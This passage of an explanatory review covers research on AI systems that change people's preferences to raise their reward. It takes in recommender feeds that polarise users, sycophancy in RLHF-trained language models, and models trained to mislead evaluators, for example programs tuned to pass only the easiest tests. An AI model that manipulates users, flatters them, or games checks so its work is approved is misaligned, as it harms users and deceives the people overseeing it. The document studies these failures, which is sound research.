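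Whether influencing preferences benefits an agent therefore depends partly on how long the changes last, and experiments with language models have found different durations. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation with a language model sharply shifted the priorities people gave to different values, but the shift had receded by their next task. An agent would gain little from such a brief change over a long horizon, though the change could still affect a rating given right after the conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) measured preferences before and after 28 days of conversations with an AI. At the end, participants assigned to personal conversations had about three times the odds of preferring an AI to a human for discussing personal matters, compared with those assigned to non-personal conversations. The comparison adjusts for initial preferences,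 but both groups talked to an AI, so it does not show how preferences would have changed without one.

The third effect is why short horizons are not safe. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more immediate engagement than a news story but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. To use invented numbers, suppose a trusting user gives 2 points to news and 3 to clickbait, while a disillusioned user gives at most 1 point to anything. A system with a one-step horizon shows clickbait. With two steps, showing clickbait first earns at most 3 + 1 = 4, while news followed by clickbait earns 2 + 3 = 5. The longer horizon postpones the clickbait to the last step, when the user's disillusionment can no longer reduce the total. If the system instead makes a new two-step plan at every step, it never reaches the last step of a plan, and it keeps showing news.

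Another of the paper's examples combines all three effects. An agent must commit either to influencing a person at every step or to leaving her alone, which earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. With a horizon of one step, the agent has no time to change her preferences. With two to five steps it can change them, but leaving her alone earns more. Influence becomes the better choice at six steps, where it earns 10 points against 6, and remains so up to fifteen. At sixteen steps it earns 15 against 16, and from then on leaving her alone is better. A designer who wanted to prevent this influence by adjusting the horizon would need to know both thresholds, and other kinds of influence in the same system could have different ones.

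Even the horizon can be hard to determine. In 2016 YouTube chose each video separately, but based the choice on how much the video was expected to increase watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly deploy such a system and refit its predictions to the new data, it moves towards the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. Their argument requires accurate predictions and a stable environment, and they doubt that real platforms fully meet either condition.

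### Eight objectives

No horizon removes every harmful incentive, so Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose, several of which resemble existing training methods.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | Converts Bob if the horizon is at least three steps |
| Final reward | Every step by her preferences at the end | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
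| Initial reward | Every step by her preferences at the start | Keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences she would have had without the system | Makes Derek a poet, and does not aim to improve on her natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for policies that leave her natural course unchanged | Rules out welcome changes, and often permits only inaction |
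| Myopic reward | Only the immediate step, by her current preferences | Shows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one version of her that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose, and can still push her away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Only policies that every version of her rates at least as highly as inaction, excluding any that another such policy improves on | Often permits only inaction |

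They compare final reward to standard RLHF, because raters judge an answer only after it has had a chance to change their minds.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal, and UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy $\pi$ has this property if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_h(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_h(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{for every reachable } h$$

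The objective works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system is allowed to encourage either career. For Bob, the objective permits only inaction, because his original self rates any exposure to conspiracy theories as worse than the system doing nothing.

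Every version of the person that the agent could bring about can veto a policy, even if the agent never brings that version about. A more capable system could turn people into a wider range of versions, so fewer policies may be acceptable to all of them. The objective also depends on what counts as inaction, which is hard to decide.

One compromise is to give each version some weight. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and future values. With fixed weights on Bob's two reward functions, the system leaves him alone if his original self gets more than about 65% of the weight, and otherwise converts him. The calculation is easy, but it again requires the two reward functions to be on the same scale, and somebody has to choose the weights.

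### Two cases with the same mathematics

Diana is tired. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she gives 10 points to inaction and −100 to a nudge. When she is energetic, she gives −100 to inaction and 100 to a nudge, even for times when she will be tired and won't want one.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions change Diana's state just as they change his, so the two cases are mathematically identical and each of the eight objectives recommends the same policy in both. Over three or more steps, the system converts Bob and nudges Diana under real-time reward, and leaves both alone under initial reward. Many people would want it to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues imagine a single environment that begins at random with one case or the other. If the correct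 answers differ, any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure must be wrong in one of the two cases.

The argument depends on an intuition that the paper does not test on anyone. Carroll and colleagues mark nudging Diana as hard to assess, because a trainer that ignores what she says on the couch may be paternalistic. But the argument needs only one pair of cases with the same structure and different right answers. Another candidate pair is talking Bob into a conspiracy theory and talking a believer out of one. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which brief AI-generated dialogues reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, with effects that lasted at least two months. If the original Bob and such a believer each score the change they face in the same way, the model treats the two cases exactly alike.

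No one could identify tampering in Everitt and colleagues' gridworld without a labelled scoring rule and conditions from outside the model. The dynamic-reward model already includes a label for the person as the source of the reward and a precise description of how the agent can change him, but it has no criterion for distinguishing acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

### Adding what the model leaves out

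One objection is that the cases look identical only because the model leaves out facts that distinguish them, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false, that exercise is usually healthy, and that Diana may have hired the trainer to push her. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on an incomplete description, but reply that in practice it would be very hard to represent everything relevant, or to get people to express it in their scores. The rewards come from asking people what they think in each state, and a tired Diana could easily report the same numbers as Bob. A designer can write a special objective for either case alone, but a social media feed affects hobbies, travel plans and political loyalties at once.

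This reply is convincing for systems with such a wide range of effects, though a fuller model could distinguish Bob from Diana. The mathematics also allows a designer to act on that difference. The paper proves that, once someone has chosen how to score whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent that choice if its states record everything that has happened so far. Adding a variable for whether a claim is false therefore isn't enough, because somebody must also decide how much falsehood should count against a change that the person comes to welcome.

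Carroll and colleagues suggest a more specific addition, which would let each reward function score changes from one version of the person to another. This is meant to include the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin emphasise. Diana on her couch might dislike the nudge but give a high score to becoming energetic, while the original Bob would give a low score to becoming a believer. The two cases would then differ formally. But Bob the believer may be glad he converted, so the designer would still have to decide which version's view of the change counts.

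Kanwal and Tran extend the dynamic-reward model and divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. The trainer could then serve Diana's commitment to fitness over her momentary wish to stay on the couch. This solution depends on giving the deeper layers priority, and it protects someone like Bob less if the system changes those layers too. Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting how far a system may move people's preferences from where a baseline policy would have left them. A single limit would treat Bob and Diana alike, since each moves equally far from the baseline.

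People's preferences also shift without any AI system trying to change them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when someone's answers to moral questions vary over time, developers have to understand why before deciding whether to follow the change. If she has thought the matter through, a developer could give her later answers more weight. If her answers merely fluctuate, the developer needs a method that tolerates noise. The scores alone may look similar in both cases.

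*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), co-authored by Carroll, argues that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A standard for personal trainers could allow some unwelcome encouragement, and one for news feeds could forbid recruiting users to conspiracy theories, so neither system would need to decide which version of its user is the real one. The people negotiating would have to settle which kinds of influence each role permits, and the systems they are discussing may already be influencing their preferences.

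## Recommender systems and their users' preferences

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or articles to show each user, and it often earns its reward from clicks. What people see can change what they want, so such a system may be able to raise its reward by changing its users. The charge that social media feeds already do this combines three claims:

- An incentive exists, because some change in users' preferences would bring the system more clicks.
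- The system can act on the incentive, because its training lets it learn the behaviour that produces the change.
- Deployed systems do act on it.

Each claim could be true while the next is false.

According to Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, engineers typically design social media's content-selection algorithms to maximise the probability that a user clicks on what she sees. He argues that the solution is to change her preferences so that she becomes more predictable, rather than simply to show her things she already likes. The algorithm can then pick items she is likely to click on. He thinks that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

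A hypothetical example shows why an app could get more clicks from a more predictable user. Suppose a user clicks on half the political articles and half the sports articles she sees, depending on a mood that the app cannot observe. The app averages 0.5 clicks per article whatever it shows her. If the feed turns her into a partisan who clicks on 90% of political articles and 5% of sports articles, the app can show her only politics and average 0.9. Her average interest in the two subjects has fallen from 50% to 47.5%, but the app can now predict which articles she will click on. This predictability helps the app only if there is something she reliably clicks on.

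A feed could also fill with partisan articles simply because users already click on them. Even a system that took no account of its effect on users would then show these articles, and any radicalisation would be a side effect. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that found X's "For You" feed wrongly treated outrage as interest. Choosing posts on that basis is closer to reward gaming than to tampering.

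### How a training method can reveal a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system can act on an incentive to change the distribution of its own inputs, a change the paper calls *auto-induced distributional shift*. A news recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by changing their interests or by driving away the users it predicts badly. If users leave, a platform's audience could become more extreme even if no individual user's views change.

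An incentive for a behaviour is called *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. Designers often try to hide an incentive to change users by making the system *myopic*, which means giving it an optimisation horizon of one step.

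To test whether this works, Krueger and colleagues used a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, but always defecting earns −0.5 per step, while always cooperating earns 0. Cooperating resembles giving up a click today to make a user more profitable tomorrow. A myopic learner should defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did.

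The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The researchers ranked the learners by reward at the last step of each interval. At that step, a learner that has been cooperating earns 0 and one that has been defecting earns −0.5, so the method copies the cooperators. In large populations the learners often cooperated, even though each one's own training still used only its immediate reward.

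The incentive also affected behavior without any selection between learners. Agents using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, again with a horizon of one step. A learner that usually repeats its last move will mostly cooperate after cooperating, which earns 0, and defect after defecting, which earns −0.5. It can then estimate that cooperation is as good as defection.

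A short horizon in the training objective therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. The same reasoning suggests that if a company runs several versions of a myopic feed for a month and keeps the one getting the most clicks at the end, it risks selecting for effects that build up over the month, even though no version's training objective includes them.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. At each step a user arrives, the recommender picks the type of article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic in the top position always increases a user's interest in it, and users become more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interests them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically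 only one type of user remained.

They acknowledge that the simulation is built to produce the shift, so it is not evidence that news sites change their readers. It shows that the choice of training method can increase the shift when the measure of success stays the same. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only when the learners' accuracy was above 60%. They tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would collect the benefit of any change it caused. This worked well in the game but not on the simulated news site.

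### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) draw the causal influence diagram for a media feed. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for each user's hidden interests. It admits an instrumental control incentive over these interests, just as the social media app's diagram admitted one over mood.

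User tampering is *learnable* if influencing the user's interests could increase the system's reward. To test whether a system *exploits* it, compare the system's policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The system exploits user tampering if the two policies ever make different recommendations in the same situation. The test therefore allows for a simpler explanation of partisan feeds, that they show outrage because users already respond to it. If a feed would show just as much outrage when outrage changed nobody's preferences, its effect on preferences isn't the reason it shows outrage.

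Their simulation applies Q-learning to a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and 0.1 for each of the other two. The key assumption is that each post from the opposing side multiplies a partisan's probability of clicking on her own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75.

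The learned policy had three phases for this user. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed her leanings. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, which she rarely clicked on but which made her more partisan. It then showed left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the same for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It showed centrists what they already preferred, since by assumption nothing could polarise them.

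This increases total clicks when, for example, the factor is 1.1. Thirty left-wing posts get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts get only 0.7 clicks, but they raise her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to the maximum, so the remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, get 17.25, for a total of about 18. If right-wing posts had no effect on her, the same plan would get 0.7 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9 clicks, and a system with accurate information about her leanings would never adopt it.

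Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude comparison policy that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the most successful source. It earned similar rewards. They find it worrying that training kept converging on the polarising policy when safer ones did about as well. But about three of the comparison policy's ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so it also gets some of the benefit of polarisation by chance.

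The assumption about opposing posts has some empirical support. One well-known experiment found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. However, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) notes that large field experiments that showed people more content from the other party have found both increases and decreases in polarisation.

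A different rule about how preferences move can remove the deliberate detour altogether. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. They represent a user's preferences $p_t$ and a recommended item $q_t$ as arrows of length 1, and measure how much she likes the item by $p_t \cdot q_t$, which runs from −1 to 1. Her new preferences point in the direction of

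$$p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\,q_t$$

where $\eta$ sets how quickly she changes. Suppose that $\eta = 0.1$ and that she starts out only mildly interested in an item, at 0.2. After 30 recommendations of the same item, her liking for it reaches 0.96. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that getting high ratings is almost trivial in this model, because the recommender can pick anything she slightly likes and repeat it.

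Replacing $q_t$ with its opposite leaves the formula unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. If a right-wing post is the exact opposite of a left-wing one, both push a left-leaning user further left by the same amount, but she enjoys only the left-wing post. A recommender therefore has no reason to start by showing her right-wing posts. Even a myopic recommender will polarise her by giving her what she likes. By Kasirzadeh and Evans' test, it would not be exploiting user tampering, since it would do the same if her preferences never changed.

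Kasirzadeh and Evans deny that user tampering is tampering with the reward function. A feed's reward function is an explicit rule that turns clicks into numbers, and the system doesn't change that rule. They treat the user as part of the environment, so they call changing her "transition tampering". Everitt and colleagues' broader notion of a reward process does include the user, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as part of the reward. But Kasirzadeh and Evans also point to a difference between the gridworld and a feed that doesn't depend on these definitions. The intended rule in the gridworld stays fixed whatever the agent does, whereas the nearest thing to an intended rule in a feed is the user's own interests, which the recommendations change.

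### Estimating the shift and penalising it

A recommender's designers could try to predict how it will change its users before they release it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The records don't contain preferences, so the model infers them using an assumed rule for how people choose between items they like to different degrees. It can then simulate how users would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

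The researchers don't try to define a bad change. They instead list some *safe shifts*, which are changes they trust not to be particularly harmful, and penalise departures from them. They use two. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences. In the other, she changes as she would have done with a feed that picked items at random, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. For a recommender $\pi$, the distance from a safe shift is

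$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) - \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\big]$$

Both terms score the items the user chose under $\pi$. The first uses her preferences $u_t^{\pi}$ under that recommender, and the second uses the preferences $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ she would have had under the safe shift. The distance is large if she enjoys what she chooses only because the recommender has changed her preferences.

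The method was tested on simulated users over ten recommendations. The table gives the total value of what the users chose, scored by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences under this recommender | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

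The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but what users chose had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, to below the myopic recommender's level, and a company that sells advertising might not accept that reduction. The results were similar when the researchers trained the recommender on users simulated by their learned model, so the method doesn't need direct access to people's preferences.

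The simulated users drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. They also choose less randomly when their preferences are near either of two points, which makes users at those points more profitable. Russell's hypothesis that predictable users are worth more is built into the simulation. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose the setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommender systems manipulate users' preferences in practice.

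### Experiments on real feeds

In the simulations, researchers decide how people change. Field experiments instead alter real users' feeds at random and measure what happens.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users engaged less with the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the experiment detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Studies of whether the amount of like-minded content on Meta's platforms affects users' attitudes also found no impact. On YouTube, researchers have found little evidence that the algorithm traps people in "filter bubbles" of increasingly polarised content, though this concerns what the algorithm shows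 people rather than how their preferences change.

Gauthier and colleagues point out that switching an algorithm off may not undo what it did when it was on. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the study could test switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between users told to switch and similar users told to stay on their existing feed.

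| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Switching it on moved users 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of political attitudes (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* that effects of this size are small by the usual conventions, but notes that they appeared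 after just seven weeks.

Neither switch significantly affected which party users identified with or their *affective polarisation* (hostility towards the opposing party). The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities.

The researchers attribute the difference between the two switches partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and users who saw it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these activists after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. This could explain why the Meta study found no effect, since its participants had already used an algorithmic feed. But the people in the switching-on group had chosen, or at least kept, the chronological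 feed, which is not X's default, so they may react differently from most users.

Piccardi and colleagues varied how often X users saw posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. They recruited 1,256 users in the summer of 2024. After three days without any change, a browser extension reranked the users' feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed these posts down, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other it added more of them, which raised exposure by 23%. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

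Users who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and users who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare this with about three years of change in American society. In short surveys inside the feed, users also reported about 5 points less anger out of 100 when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points more when they saw more. The effects on anger had disappeared by the survey at the end of the experiment.

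Piccardi and colleagues (2024) found no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they liked and shared. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

### Why a shift does not reveal an incentive

The experiments on X are good evidence that a feed can change at least its users' political opinions and feelings. The system has an incentive to change users only if the change itself increases its reward.

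The evidence that changing users' preferences increases engagement is weak. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the algorithm raised engagement and moved opinions to the right, but users may have engaged more simply because they found the posts more interesting, regardless of any change in their opinions. Piccardi and colleagues' results suggest that hostility does not increase engagement much within a week, but they do not rule out a larger effect. Users who saw more hostile posts shared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

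The experiments also don't show why X's algorithm promotes the posts it does. It may promote conservative content because its engineers or owner prefer that, because such posts get clicks immediately, or because they make people use X more later. Only the last explanation fits Russell's account. His hypothesis is also about how predictable users become, which can't be measured by how coldly they feel towards the other party. Piccardi and colleagues chose the ranking in their study themselves, so its effects show how a feed can change people, regardless of what X's own system has learned.

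Null results have the same limitation. A system could have an incentive to change its users but fail to do so, or it could change their tastes in music or shopping without changing their politics.

Kasirzadeh and Evans' comparison can't be run on real people because it requires a world in which recommendations have no effect on preferences. A platform could approximate it with the method of Carroll and colleagues. It would train one recommender on simulated users who change in response to their feed and another on simulated users who don't, then check whether the two recommend different things. The result would be only as reliable as the simulated users. Until someone does this with a deployed system, the claim that recommenders change users' preferences because doing so increases their reward remains a plausible hypothesis about systems with long horizons, which platforms including YouTube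 and Meta have worked on.

### If every recommendation influences someone

Chronological feeds and newspaper front pages also influence their readers, so defenders of recommender systems can argue that influence alone is not a fault. The researchers who worry about these systems mostly agree. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a device that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, it reduces collisions and so changes the distribution of its own inputs, which is what its designers want.

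Krueger and colleagues object to how a system improves its score. A news recommender that becomes more accurate by changing its readers has changed its task instead of doing it. They want to hide the incentive to do this, not give the system an incentive to keep people as they are, so readers could still change their minds after seeing a good argument. This reply deals well with deliberate manipulation but doesn't address harmful side effects.

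Carroll and colleagues, however, argue that because every recommender changes its users, choosing a recommender means choosing how they will change. A designer who looks only at engagement has in effect decided that the change doesn't matter. They recommend comparing the likely changes before release and investigating any that depart far from the safe shifts.

However, their baseline is not neutral. In their simulation, the random feed also moved users away from their initial preferences, towards one of the two points where choices are less random, while the long-horizon recommender moved them towards the other. The penalty also applies to welcome changes, such as a love of birdwatching that a user would not have found through random posts. Dean and Morgenstern instead propose mixing recommendations so that a user's preferences stay close to their starting point, and show that this is possible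 if the available content is varied enough. Like scoring by initial preferences, this risks locking in whatever views a user had when joining.

Piccardi and colleagues avoid the question of baselines by judging the content. They propose that platforms rank posts lower if they undermine shared democratic values, regardless of why the algorithm promoted them. Someone then has to decide which values count, and the remedy is also an attempt to change how people feel. Their participants had agreed to take part in an experiment, but about three-quarters noticed no effect on their experience of X. A platform that adopted the same ranking for everyone could make its users warmer towards their political opponents without most of them knowing.

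## Language models trained on human approval

A language model can win its raters' approval by gaming a bias they already have, such as a preference for answers that agree with them. Its answers can also raise its ratings by changing what raters believe or want, which is closer to tampering.

Any answer changes some of a rater's beliefs, if only about that answer, so it helps to ask whether she would now score a new answer from another assistant differently. If a model's confident mistake fools her but doesn't change how she scores later answers, the model has exploited a weakness in her judgement. If weeks of praise from the model have led her to mark down any answer that criticises her, it has changed how she rates answers. On a broader reading of tampering, fooling her even once would count, because her beliefs are part of the reward process.

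### Raters' taste for agreement

Most of the evidence concerns *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had trained partly on human feedback. The assistants gave warmer comments on a poem or an argument if the user said she liked or had written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

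To test whether human feedback encourages this behaviour, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of paid raters' choices. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

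A second test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

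These raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show that well-written falsehoods are hard to recognise, which is a different weakness from liking to be agreed with. Both weaknesses existed before the model exploited them, so this is evidence of gaming.

Agreement can also be the right response, for example when the user is correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore classified users' claims by whether they were valid before testing whether raters preferred the more agreeable answer. They used three datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid raters choose between answers as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote between two models' answers. Community Alignment collects the choices of raters in five countries. The table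 shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. They add that if most users in a dataset are right, a model could still learn to agree in general, even from sound ratings. The bias also depends on who the raters are, since visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims and Community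 Alignment's raters did not.

### How training enlarges a small bias

A mild bias in the ratings can still produce a very sycophantic model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Take a prompt $x$ in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers $y$ into those that agree with it and those that correct it. The RLHF objective, with its penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, has the exact solution

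$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with the false belief. Let $M_{\text{agree}}$ and $M_{\text{correct}}$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and its correcting answers. The change in the probability of agreement is then

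$$P^*(\text{agree}) - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,\big(M_{\text{agree}} - M_{\text{correct}}\big)}{Z}$$

Agreement becomes more common if and only if $M_{\text{agree}} > M_{\text{correct}}$.

For an example with invented numbers, suppose that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model this corresponds to a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. Suppose also that the starting model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time. If corrections score 0 and agreeing answers score 0.41, then at $\beta = 1$ the two averages are 1 and 1.5. The formula gives an increase of $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 / 1.15$, or about 9 points. A weaker penalty allows a much larger increase:

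| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of agreeing after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

The raters' bias is 60% in every row, so a model's endorsement of almost every false belief is not evidence that its raters have changed.

When the penalty is strong, only the average scores matter, but a few very high scores can outweigh the rest when it is weak. Suppose that every correction scores 0, while agreeing answers score −1 nine times out of ten and 3 otherwise. Agreeing answers score −0.6 on average, so at $\beta = 10$ agreement falls from 30% to 29%. But at $\beta = 1$, $M_{\text{agree}}$ is about 2.34, and agreement rises to 50%. A developer who compared only average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy even at $\beta = 1$.

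Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on factual questions accompanied by a user's wrong suggestion or unjustified challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others.

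Sharma and colleagues found that optimising for the Claude 2 reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so approval-based training cannot be its only source.

The theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation. It also holds the raters' preferences fixed, so it describes only gaming. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe any mistake it contains. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users should encourage sycophancy more than ratings from separate annotators do.

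### Approval without correctness

A rater who wants the truth can still reward a falsehood if she can't recognise it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this weakness before and after training. In one task a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, which the researchers did not use in the training reward.

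The question-answering model was trained against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model for programming. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with a couple of simple tests, so a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

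The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. These evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They saw work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved before and after |
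|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers after training. The evaluators did not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

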